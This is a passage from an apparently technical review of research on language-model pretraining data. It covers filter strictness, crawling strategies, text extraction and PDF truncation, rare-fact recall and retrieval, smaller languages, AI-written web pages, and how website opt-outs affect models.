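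But repetition helps only if the filter is good. Another of the filtered German datasets they tested, with 21 billion tokens, did worse than random text when repeated 4.8 times. The gain from strict filtering also came largely from questions that resemble school exams. The model trained once on merely coherent text scored 42.7 on the easier science questions, compared with 50.6 for the core, but it was slightly better than the core at predicting the last word of a passage.

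### Why larger budgets favour looser filters

Larger training runs seem to call for less strict filters, even when there is enough good text to avoid repeats. In the BETR experiments, the team trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC and fitted scaling laws to the scores. The 3% cut was best below about 10²¹ operations, the 10% cut at around 10²², and the 30% cut beyond 10²³. They summarise the best percentage to keep as

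$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\; C^{0.25}$$

where *C* is the number of training operations. The share doubles each time the compute grows sixteenfold. The 30% result comes from extending the fitted curves, since the models they fitted used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues had found something similar in 2024 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They had to repeat the smaller filtered datasets, and repetition alone favours a looser filter when training is long. The BETR team found the same trend without repeating any data. They think small models need carefully chosen text, while large ones can also learn from noisier and more varied documents.

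The formula has a consequence for crawling. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount of text a run needs grows with the square root of the compute. Dividing it by the best share gives the size of the pool:

| Training operations | Text needed | Best share | Pool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 58 billion | 7% | 0.8 trillion |
| 10²³ | 580 billion | 22% | 2.6 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 trillion | 71% | 8.1 trillion |

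Each row has a hundred times the compute and ten times the text of the row before, but only about three times the pool, because the looser cut keeps a larger share of it. The last row is only an illustration, since it extends the formula far beyond the experiments. Loosening the cut also helps much less when developers train a small model on a very large amount of text. In BETR's experiments with a fixed model size, the best cut loosened much more slowly as training tokens were added, so the pool would have to grow almost as fast as the text.

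In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested training with no filter at all. They compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, a rule about common English words, kept 50% of the text, and the strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2%. The smallest models did better with filtered text. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the raw text for enough passes gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions.

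They then added documents with their words in random order. Large models eventually reached a lower loss with these than without them, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. Documents made of random letters hurt a small model but did little harm to large ones.

The compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rose steeply with the size of the pool. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. For the whole 240-trillion-token DCLM pool, Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. That projection extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested. They also measured mainly the loss, and in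 Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, stricter filtering sometimes worsened the loss while improving test scores.

These results fit those of Fang and colleagues better than they first appear to. Fang and colleagues' largest models took about 1.9 × 10²² operations to train. For that budget, the BETR formula gives 15% as the best share to keep, not far from the 10% they kept. Aynetdinov and colleagues' largest German models took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, for which the formula gives 7%, and they kept 5%. The match is rough because the pools had already been filtered in different ways. But both experiments on repetition used budgets at which a strict filter is also best under the BETR formula.

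As the training budget grows, each further pass over the best documents teaches the model less, and a larger model can learn from mediocre documents without losing what it gets from good ones. At some point, training on a mediocre page for the first time improves the model more than training on a good page for the twentieth.

A developer who reaches that point can get more training text by loosening its filters instead of crawling again. Keeping 20% of the existing pool instead of 10% doubles the training text without fetching any new pages. A new crawl as large as the existing pool would also double it while keeping the stricter 10% cut, but no single monthly crawl is close to that size.

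### Choosing pages before keeping them

A developer can also get more good text from a crawl by fetching different pages. Most crawlers prioritize pages or sites with many links to them, but the number of links has little to do with what filters later keep. Yu and colleagues designed a crawler that uses the filter's scores instead. It starts from 10,000 random addresses, uses the DCLM classifier to score every page they link to, follows the links from the 10,000 best, and repeats until it has 20 million pages. The method works because pages with high scores tend to link to others with high scores.

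The model trained on these pages scored 0.213, or 95% of the 0.224 scored by a model trained on pages selected from a pool 45 times as large. A model trained on the same number of pages from a crawler guided by the number of incoming links scored 0.156. The score rose to 0.187 when that crawler collected twice as many pages and kept the better half. By extrapolation, the crawler would have needed 96 million pages to match the score that the new method reached with 20 million.

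On that basis, the new crawler needs only 21% as many pages. But it has to download a page before it can score it, and counting every download, which is what matters to the websites, raises the figure to 48%, or about 46 million pages. A random crawler that downloaded 40 million pages and kept the best half reached 88% of the top score, so the new crawler still has an advantage over simple selection, but a smaller one than the 21% figure suggests.

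Yu and colleagues simulated all of this on ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index, which probably already excluded much of the web's spam. The simulated pages never changed, and the crawler didn't have to wait between requests to the same site. Almost everything it collected came from the top tenth of pages until it had about 13 million, and then that share began to fall. The team suspects the collection had too few links between the remaining good pages. A developer who wants far more than 2% of the pool, or who already has most of the good pages, would probably benefit less.

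In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who works at Common Crawl, studied a method that requires scoring fewer pages. Differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in pages' scores, depending on the classifier, so a crawler can fetch and score three pages from a site before deciding whether to fetch the rest. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per download as crawling every site to the same shallow depth, though the advantage fell to 1.7 times as the crawl budget grew.

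Common Crawl doesn't currently choose pages this way, because it aims to provide a general sample of the web. Across 5.7 million sites in an early 2024 crawl, the share of a site's known pages that Common Crawl fetched had almost no correlation with their quality (−0.08). Ostendorff estimates that the crawler had the addresses of 58 million good pages that it didn't fetch, containing very roughly 58 billion tokens. For comparison, Su and colleagues kept 76 to 106 billion tokens from an average crawl, though with a different filter. About 62% of the good pages that the crawler didn't fetch were on 6.5% of the sites.

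The estimate assumes that those pages are as good as the ones Common Crawl fetched from the same sites, but nobody has fetched them to check. Other crawls may already contain many of them. Ostendorff didn't train any models either. Letting a classifier choose which pages to crawl is also riskier than filtering them afterwards, because a developer can loosen a filter later and recover what it rejected, but a page that the crawler never fetched may be gone by then.

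### Text missing from pages already found

Some additional text can be obtained without more crawling, because it is in stored pages that earlier processing handled badly. Extraction tools keep different parts of a page, so the same page can pass later filters with one tool and fail with another. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common tools on the same pages and then applied the DCLM pipeline to each version. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, only 39% survived with more than one.

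With the same filtering cutoff for all three tools, combining the pages that survived with any of them gave about 46% more tokens than using the usual tool alone. Loosening the cutoff slightly for two of the tools raised the increase to 71%, or 58% after the team removed the near-copies that combining had reintroduced. An archive of 100 crawls would need about 70 more to grow by 71%, even if each new crawl added as much new text as the average so far.

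The extra text seems to be about as good as the rest. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens, averaged 47.6 with the largest combined set and 47.4 with the original. Loosening the original set's filter until it was almost as large as the combined set gave 47.1. These differences are too small to mean much, since repeated runs of smaller models varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The gaps were larger on MMLU, where the original set gave 52.9, the combined set 50.8 and the loosened set 47.4. When Li and colleagues trained smaller models on deliberately limited amounts of text, the combined sets did better because their text was repeated fewer times.

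The choice of tool matters even more for pages with tables. One of the three tools usually deletes the tables. The team mixed pages with tables into the training text and tested models on questions about tables from Wikipedia. The models answered 11.9%, 3.7% or 1.6% of the questions correctly, depending on the tool. A developer who saw only the 1.6% result might conclude that the web lacks useful tables and crawl more pages to find them.

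PDFs lose text for a different reason. Common Crawl used to cut files off at 1 mebibyte, which was enough for nearly all web pages but not for long documents. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) measured the loss in 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, using complete copies that another project had downloaded. The limit had truncated 23% of the documents, but these held 63% of the text. Half of the text was in 3% of the documents that contained any.

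The stored fragments are of little use because a PDF often keeps the index that a program needs to find its pages at the end of the file. Cutting off the end can make even the stored part unreadable. When Foppiano cut the complete files at the old limit, two common tools recovered 11.4% and 1.4% of the text in the affected documents. More than half of the text in the collection was therefore unavailable to anyone who had only the crawl.

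The current limit of 5 mebibytes would still cut off 6% of these documents, and those 6% contain 30% of the text. Raising it further would help less and less, because much of the remaining text is in very large files. Foppiano instead recommends a separate policy for fetching large PDFs. A developer can fetch them using the existing list of addresses, but only while the files are still online. FinePDFs refetched the documents that Common Crawl had cut off and recovered 53.5% of them.

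## Which text is still worth crawling for?

For a developer with a large archive, new text is worth most when it covers recent events or is in a language with few pages online, and much less when it repeats facts that thousands of older pages already mention. This difference barely shows in the average loss.

### Rare facts

How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how many training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched several public training sets and counted, for each trivia question, the documents that named both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents matched, and over 55% when about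 10,000 did.

That is a gain in accuracy of ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, or three for each doubling. If a developer has 100 crawls and the next one adds 1% to the number of documents that mention each fact, accuracy would rise by 0.04 points at the same rate. A real crawl wouldn't add exactly 1% for every fact, but web collections do seem to mention the same facts most often. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in five collections, and the rankings correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.97. They therefore expected little benefit from a more varied collection, or from one five times as large.

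Their counts of relevant documents are approximate. Of 300 documents they checked by hand, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best where relevant documents were fewest, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder.

The team also tested the effect directly by training one model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and another on C4 without the relevant documents for 100 questions at each level of frequency. The removed documents made up about 30% of the dataset. The second model did much worse on facts that had appeared in many documents. Removing the documents made little difference for facts that had appeared in only a few, because the first model hadn't learned those facts either. A single new page about an obscure subject would have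 been almost useless to a model of that size.

Newer and larger models recall more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the references from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. With *P* for a model's parameters and *S* for the number of scholarly works on the topic, they fitted

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(a\log_{10}P + b\log_{10}S + c\right)$$

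where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit to 16 models gave *a* = 1.48 and *b* = 0.46. Doubling a model's parameters therefore helps as much as a ninefold increase in the literature on the topic. Even so, the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

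Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in scores. The number of works on a topic is only a stand-in for how much text on it the models saw, which nobody outside the companies knows, and a larger literature also contains more facts to learn. In a smaller test, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used each paper's citation count instead. Across 100 generated references, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count and levelled off at around a thousand citations, so further mentions of a paper seem to add little beyond that point.

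A model may answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two of these reversed the usual order, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where Oasis first played.

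GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed the recall test on 26% to 34% of them. When they reasoned before answering, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%. With rare facts, the main problem was recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of articles and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

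For facts like these, a new crawl could only add more mentions, which a developer can produce by rewriting pages it already has. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers often train on it several times.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements among web documents that DCLM's quality classifier had scored poorly. For example, one document dated Mother Teresa's birth to 26 August 1910 and another to 27 August. They then tested whether models could give both answers. The three best models gave at least one of the answers, and no wrong ones, on more than 97% of 1,094 questions, but the best model gave both on only 52%. Models gave both answers more often when more documents supported the less common one.

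Even the best models may not know many of the facts on the pages that filters reject. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they could confirm both answers in authoritative sources elsewhere on the web, such as Wikipedia. That rule excludes facts found only on a single obscure page, which are the facts a developer most needs the crawl for.

### Looking facts up instead

A model can also use a page it never trained on. In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. One such passage can help as much as thousands of mentions in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval with GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Giving the models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer raised accuracy most for rare facts. A simple keyword search that returned three paragraphs also helped with facts of every frequency, and again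 most with rare ones.

The team estimated that, without retrieval, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This estimate extends the trend to models millions of times larger than any they tested, so the figure itself is unreliable.

Retrieval doesn't necessarily require new text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM. For each question, they then retrieved five passages from a store of further DCLM text. They found that the loss on correct answers fell with the logarithm of the store's size:

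$$L = L_0(N,D) - g(N,D)\,\log(1+\eta R)$$

*L*₀ is the loss without retrieval, *R* is the number of tokens in the store, *η* is a constant, and *g* depends on the model's size and training. A store with one token per parameter (3 billion tokens for the largest model) typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed with stores up to 20 times that size.

A store filled with text that the models had already trained on still gave 72% to 92% of the gain from unseen text, so most of the benefit came from being able to look up the passage when answering. The tests mostly covered school science, common sense and general knowledge, where many different passages can help. For a question about an obscure machine, a store without the manual may be no help, however large it is.

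*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports similar results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Most of the questions can be answered with Wikipedia and the web pages listed as their sources. Accuracy depended far more on having the few pages with the answers than on the amount of other text. Adding general web text to a store with 22 billion tokens of Wikipedia improved accuracy only a little, and adding it when the store also held the listed pages slightly reduced accuracy.

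Retrieval replaces training on a page, but a program still has to download the page. It can do so when a user asks a question, instead of collecting two billion pages in advance. Finding the right page requires a search index, which somebody has to build by crawling, but a developer can pay to use another company's index.

### Specialist subjects

Much specialist text is missing from web crawls, and another broad crawl would add almost none of it. Common Crawl has nothing from behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block its crawler, as Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. That excludes much of what people post on the major social networks, even publicly. A crawler that visits a subscription journal typically gets only the abstract and a login form, however often it returns. Many textbooks, technical standards and legal databases are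 also available only to people who pay.

Universities and authors, however, put free copies of many papers and theses online. A developer can best collect them by crawling those sites, as the operators of the German university archive and the Olmo 3 team did.

Experiments by Sedova and colleagues suggest that collecting more specialist text is worthwhile even when a developer can train repeatedly on the text it already has. Besides German, they tested mathematical pages, mixing 10 million, 100 million or a billion unique tokens of them with plentiful general text. They repeated the scarce text as often as was useful. The lowest loss they could reach still fell predictably as they added unique tokens, and they report the same pattern for mathematics as for German.

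Looser filtering can also help when a collection is small. Sedova and colleagues treated the documents that DCLM's classifier scored highest as the scarce text. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% of documents and 2.33 with the top 10%. A developer collecting text on a specialist subject could likewise include documents that are only partly about it.

Some neglected information is on ordinary public pages. Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, and the average share of questions with both answers was 39% for people, organisations and events, 12% for government and civic affairs, and 6% for consumer products. The researchers suspect that details such as vote counts and product prices appear less often in training text, and that models do better on well-known people because they train repeatedly on Wikipedia. Prices also change, so a model that remembers an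 old page perfectly can still give the wrong price.

### Smaller languages

Common Crawl publishes the share of its HTML pages in each language, based on each page's main language as identified by a program that recognises 160 languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, repeats the official figures for the August 2026 crawl. In that crawl, 122 language codes each had less than 0.1% of pages. A few are for extinct or invented languages, but others are for languages with tens of millions of speakers.

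In a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, for example, roughly 270,000 (0.0127%) were in Gujarati and 98,000 (0.0046%) were in Amharic. The report says Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and Amharic about 35 million. These pages still include the duplicates, menus and spam that developers remove from English text.

Text in these languages is scarce partly because people publish little in them and partly because of where the crawler looks. Common Crawl has asked the public for addresses of non-English sites. According to an early progress report, 67 people had made 266 contributions, which added over 4,700 addresses to the crawler's starting list. Although that is tiny beside two billion pages, one address can lead the crawler to a whole site and to others it links to. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) writes that Common Crawl increasingly focuses on languages that large web datasets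 overlook.

A small collection gains much more from new text than a large one. With the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, doubling a collection of 5 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.13 nats, while doubling one of 15 trillion lowers it by 0.007. Per new token, the reduction is about 56,000 times as large for the smaller collection. The coefficients come from models trained mainly on English, and they assume the model trains only on the collection. If the collection is in another language and the model also trains on English, each new page helps less, so the real difference is smaller.

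English can replace some of the missing text in other languages. Sedova and colleagues mixed small amounts of German, French or Swahili with practically unlimited English. For a model with 539 million parameters trained on 50 million unique German tokens, the best mixture was 1.9% German.

They summarise the contribution of the two languages with another version of effective data:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)\,D + \tau\,D_T$$

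*D* is the total number of training tokens, *h* is the share in the scarce language, and *D*ₜ is the effective amount of scarce text after allowing for repeats. The constant *τ* measures how much more a token in the scarce language is worth than one in English. In this formula, more English text keeps helping even after repeating the scarce text stops adding anything. A developer who adds English can therefore train for longer and use a larger model than the scarce text alone would allow.

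Adding text in another language doesn't make the scarce text unnecessary. The best loss on German kept falling as the unique German text grew from 50 million to a billion tokens, at every model size. Sedova and colleagues also cite 2025 bilingual experiments by Seto and colleagues, in which good text in a second language could replace only part of the missing text. Both results concern general language ability. A model can learn what a verb does or how to add fractions from English pages, but those pages seldom cover a local council's decisions in Gujarat.

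Another crawl adds only modestly to the hundreds of millions of German pages already in public datasets, but even a few thousand good Amharic pages can be a noticeable share of the Amharic text a developer has. General crawls collect fewer than 100,000 Amharic pages a month, including pages already collected in earlier crawls, so most of the gain would have to come from searching specifically for good Amharic pages.

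### Recent text

A model's training text ends at some date, and the model gets worse at predicting text written after that date. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested how well regular new crawls fix this by giving a model 114 Common Crawl releases, from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time. Each crawl had 100 to 500 billion tokens after filtering.

They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then updated them after each of the other 113 crawls, up to a total of 440 billion tokens. For comparison, they also trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of crawls, each on all the crawls available by then. These seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens altogether.

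Training only on each new crawl kept the model current but made it much worse at predicting pages from earlier years. The remedy was to mix in text from older crawls and, with each update, to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. With both changes, the updated model nearly matched the retrained series on general web text, averaged over all the months, using 2.6 times less computation. The comparison somewhat favors the updated model on recent pages, because the latest retrained model could be almost two years out of date.

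The updates needed only a small part of each crawl. After the first month, the model trained on about 2.9 billion tokens per update. In one of the main settings, half of these, or about 1.5 billion, came from the new crawl, which is between 0.3% and 1.5% of the tokens left in each crawl after filtering. Larger models would use more, but a developer who mainly wants to keep a model current can do a lot with a small sample of each crawl.

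The best balance between new and old text depended on the subject. Old text helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a long-established programming library. It could hurt performance on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. This is probably because old answers describe functions that newer versions have changed or removed. Recent pages can therefore be valuable for correcting outdated information, even when an archive already has plenty of text on the subject.

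Retrieval can supply many recent facts too, such as last night's election result. It is probably less convenient when a task depends on hundreds of small changes, such as writing a program that uses a new version of a library. The model may not look up those changes because it may be unable to identify which parts of its training are out of date.

### Pages written with AI

Recent crawls also contain much more text written by language models. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last crawl had AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures cover only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of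 the pages Common Crawl fetched.

A program that detects AI-written text makes mistakes in both directions, so its raw count can be too high or too low. Let *s* be the share of AI-written pages that it flags and *e* the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. If the true share of AI-written pages is *p*, the detector flags a share *f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, which gives

$$p = \frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

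To find *e*, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, on 30 crawls from before 2022. They assumed that nearly everything it flagged there was human-written. On that assumption, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A stronger commercial detector supported the assumption, flagging only two of 20,100 pages from those crawls, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

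The estimate of *s*, the share of AI-written text that the detector catches, comes from collections of text known to be AI-written. It excludes one collection that resembled the detector's training examples, because the detector recognised those almost perfectly. On the rest, the detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. If it flags 27% of English-only pages, the formula gives a true AI-written share of 33%. On mixed-language pages, a 27% flag rate would be slightly below the false-alarm rate.

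The actual estimate comes from a larger statistical model that does this for many groups of pages at once, allows the error rates to change after 2021, and carries the uncertainty into the results. The resulting range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. The team also ran a second detector on pages containing English, but it did hardly better than chance in the fitted model, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the first detector. In other languages, the first detector caught only 36% of known AI-written text, most of which came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the team had no labelled examples.

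The differences between groups of pages are large enough to survive a good deal of error:

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English detected | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A domain is central if many other well-linked domains link to it. The most central group has a few hundred domains, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union. The least central group contains 90% of all domains, including small businesses and personal sites. The two least central groups account for 79% of the overall increase since 2021, but much of their contribution comes from their size, since they hold 70.5% of the pages.

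The share is probably higher than 24% among the next crawl's new pages, because the overall figure includes pages that people wrote before 2022, and a developer with an archive already has many of those. Extending the crawl to less central sites would raise it further.

It is harder to tell whether this makes a crawl less useful for training. Visokay and colleagues didn't train any models, but Hugging Face trained small ones on text from each crawl separately when it built FineWeb. Phrases typical of chatbots had become more common in the crawls after ChatGPT's release, but models trained on those crawls weren't noticeably worse. That test ended in early 2024, when Visokay and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of .com pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text, so it can't show what happens at today's levels.

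In the rewriting experiments described earlier, adding rewritten text often helped, but training only on rewritten text did harm. The developers in those experiments chose the original pages themselves and knew which text a model had written. When developers crawl the web, they don't know which text a model wrote or which pages it was based on.

An AI-written page can still contain new information. If a restaurant owner has a chatbot write a page from the new menu and opening hours, the facts are as fresh as if the owner had written it. A thousand chatbot-written articles on the causes of the First World War, however, would add almost nothing to what earlier models learned. Both kinds of page would count equally in the 24%, since detection is based only on the wording. Where the facts came from probably matters more to a developer than whether AI wrote the page.

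Removing every flagged page would therefore lose some useful text and still leave a lot of AI-written text behind. If 328 of 1,000 English-only pages were AI-written, then at the error rates above, the detector would remove 238 of them along with 30 human-written pages. Of the 732 pages left, 90 (12%) would still be AI-written. On mixed-language pages, the same filter would remove more than a quarter of the human-written text.

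### Where another crawl is worth most

Recent text is the most worth crawling for, because reprocessing an old archive can't produce it. Developers seem to need only a small amount of it compared with a full crawl. Text in smaller languages is the next most worthwhile. For these languages, a few billion new tokens could lower the loss more than trillions of English ones, but a general crawl finds them too slowly to be the best way to collect them. Free academic documents are similar, and the sites that host them seem to have relatively little AI-written text.

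The case for crawling is weakest for more English pages from little-linked commercial sites. These pages mostly repeat facts that good models have already stored, and they are the most likely to be AI-written. Some will still have the only description of something a user later asks about. But developers can't easily identify those pages in advance, and one mention may not be enough for a model to learn a fact, so retrieval is usually the better way to use them.

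## What happens to a model when websites opt out?

A small model trained without text from sites that block AI crawlers scores about as well on general tests as one trained with it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training two models that differed only in whether their text included those sites. Removing part of the web from the training text is the most direct way to measure what that part adds, since scaling laws treat all text as average. But the model trained without those sites did worse in a few subjects, and the experiment's design could have hidden other losses.

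### How many sites opt out

Sites usually opt out by disallowing AI crawlers in robots.txt. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026, using the domains that Common Crawl had recorded. The share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Many website owners didn't choose to opt out themselves. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, began adding an opt-out to its customers' files by default in the late summer of 2026, and this setting accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%.

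The true rates are probably higher, because Common Crawl's records leave out most sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites that Common Crawl had recorded. Some sites also block crawlers through the network that delivers their pages, and the files Lawenda collected don't show these blocks.

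Popular sites opt out far more often than others. Lawenda also cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) on the million most popular sites and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2026) on news. The definitions differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

| Sites | What counts as opting out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sites in five countries | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% |
| 131 German sites in the worldwide top 10,000 | Any opt-out from AI training | 31.3% |
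| Top million sites | Blocking OpenAI's GPTBot completely | 10.6% |
| Reputable news sites | Blocking at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |
| Misinformation sites | Blocking at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |

Large sites hold more text than small ones, so opt-outs remove a larger share of text than of sites.

### Training without the opted-out text

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl. They removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected years before the site opted out. This cut 8% of the tokens. For another version, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had opted out, which cut about 4% more.

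They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. They use the term "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance between models trained with and without opted-out text.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | Average without WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 41.4 |

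In the middle column, the apparent slight gain from removing text comes entirely from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. The first model scored 52.2% and the second 57.5%, a difference more likely due to chance than to training on fewer newspapers. Without that test, the first model is ahead by 0.3 points. The third model's ten scores average 42.75, the same as the second model's, rather than the published 42.6. None of these differences is large enough to mean much.

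The models trained without opted-out text did worse on questions about facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical sites have many of the tables, and that newspapers help models resist false claims. Many of these scientific and biomedical sites block crawlers, as do many newspapers. The gap on these tests was smaller in models trained for longer.

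In a second experiment, they trained a model without opted-out text, then put some of that text back for the last stretch of training. They did this separately for news, medicine, and mathematics and science. Only the medical text seemed to help consistently. In the longer runs, with 1.7 trillion tokens in total, it raised the score on questions from biomedical papers from 61.4 to 63.0 and the score on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Putting back text on other subjects changed the biomedical score by at most 0.2 points and the claims score by at most 1.1. In the shorter runs, with 100 billion tokens, the medical text raised the claims score by only 0.6 points and lowered the biomedical score by 0.4.

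The comparison between subjects isn't fair, though, and the medical sites may have stood out simply because they supplied more text. They had about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion for the mathematics and science sites and 1 billion for the news sites. The team mixed each group in at its natural frequency, so the last 100 billion tokens of the longer runs included roughly 220 million tokens of opted-out medical text but only 22 million of news.

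### Copies on other sites

Removing news publishers didn't lower scores even on tests about political claims and recently changed facts. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other sites that republish news or report the same facts. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of about 50 words with a New York Times page. After they removed the opted-out sites, 0.267% still did, so three quarters of the matches remained. Some of these were on blogs that had copied whole articles. About 91% of the matches with Medical Xpress, a science news site, remained, partly because the site itself republishes university press releases and agency reports.

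A 50-word match can also be just a quotation, so these figures overstate how many full articles remained. But they help explain why this experiment found much less harm than the one by Kandpal and colleagues. That experiment removed every relevant document for each question, whereas an opt-out removes only one site's account of a fact.

### What the experiment could have missed

The full dataset had about 4.9 trillion tokens and the filtered one 4.5 trillion, but each model was trained on only 100 billion. The model trained on the filtered dataset therefore saw other pages in place of the opted-out ones. This means the experiment tests a change in the mixture of text, not the amount, and a developer who trains on everything it has could see a different result.

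The small sample also makes it hard to detect lost facts. If the 100 billion tokens were a random sample, the model trained with opted-out text read only about one in fifty of the stored copies of New York Times articles. Fan and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Times articles. The model trained with opted-out text answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without it 27.5%. Guessing gets 25%, so the first model was only about 4 points above guessing and had little knowledge of the articles to lose. Fan and colleagues interpret the difference between the models as a loss of specific knowledge, but with 1,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is as large as the difference.

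DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of the questions without seeing the articles. It had written the questions, which may have helped, but GPT-4o scored 89.8%. Much larger models could therefore be harmed more when websites opt out.

Research on books also suggests that model size matters. Jia and Nagaraj tested whether models had learned from Books3, a collection of pirated books, by hiding a character's name in a passage and asking models to supply it. According to *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of their study, they covered 12,916 books and reported that inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21% to 23% for GPT models and by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They detected no gain for a Llama model with 8 billion, which is still five times the size of the models that Fan and colleagues trained. The study shows that larger models can absorb text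 that has no measurable effect on a small one. It doesn't show that the larger models became more useful, because filling in a name tests memory more than ability.

Another difference is that Fan and colleagues removed everything a site had ever published, while a developer who obeys an opt-out only from the day it appears keeps the older pages and loses what the site publishes afterwards. After a few years, a model trained on those pages would have learned plenty about how newspapers write but less about what they had recently reported. Standard tests of school science and common sense wouldn't detect that gap in recent knowledge.

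### Opt-outs at full scale

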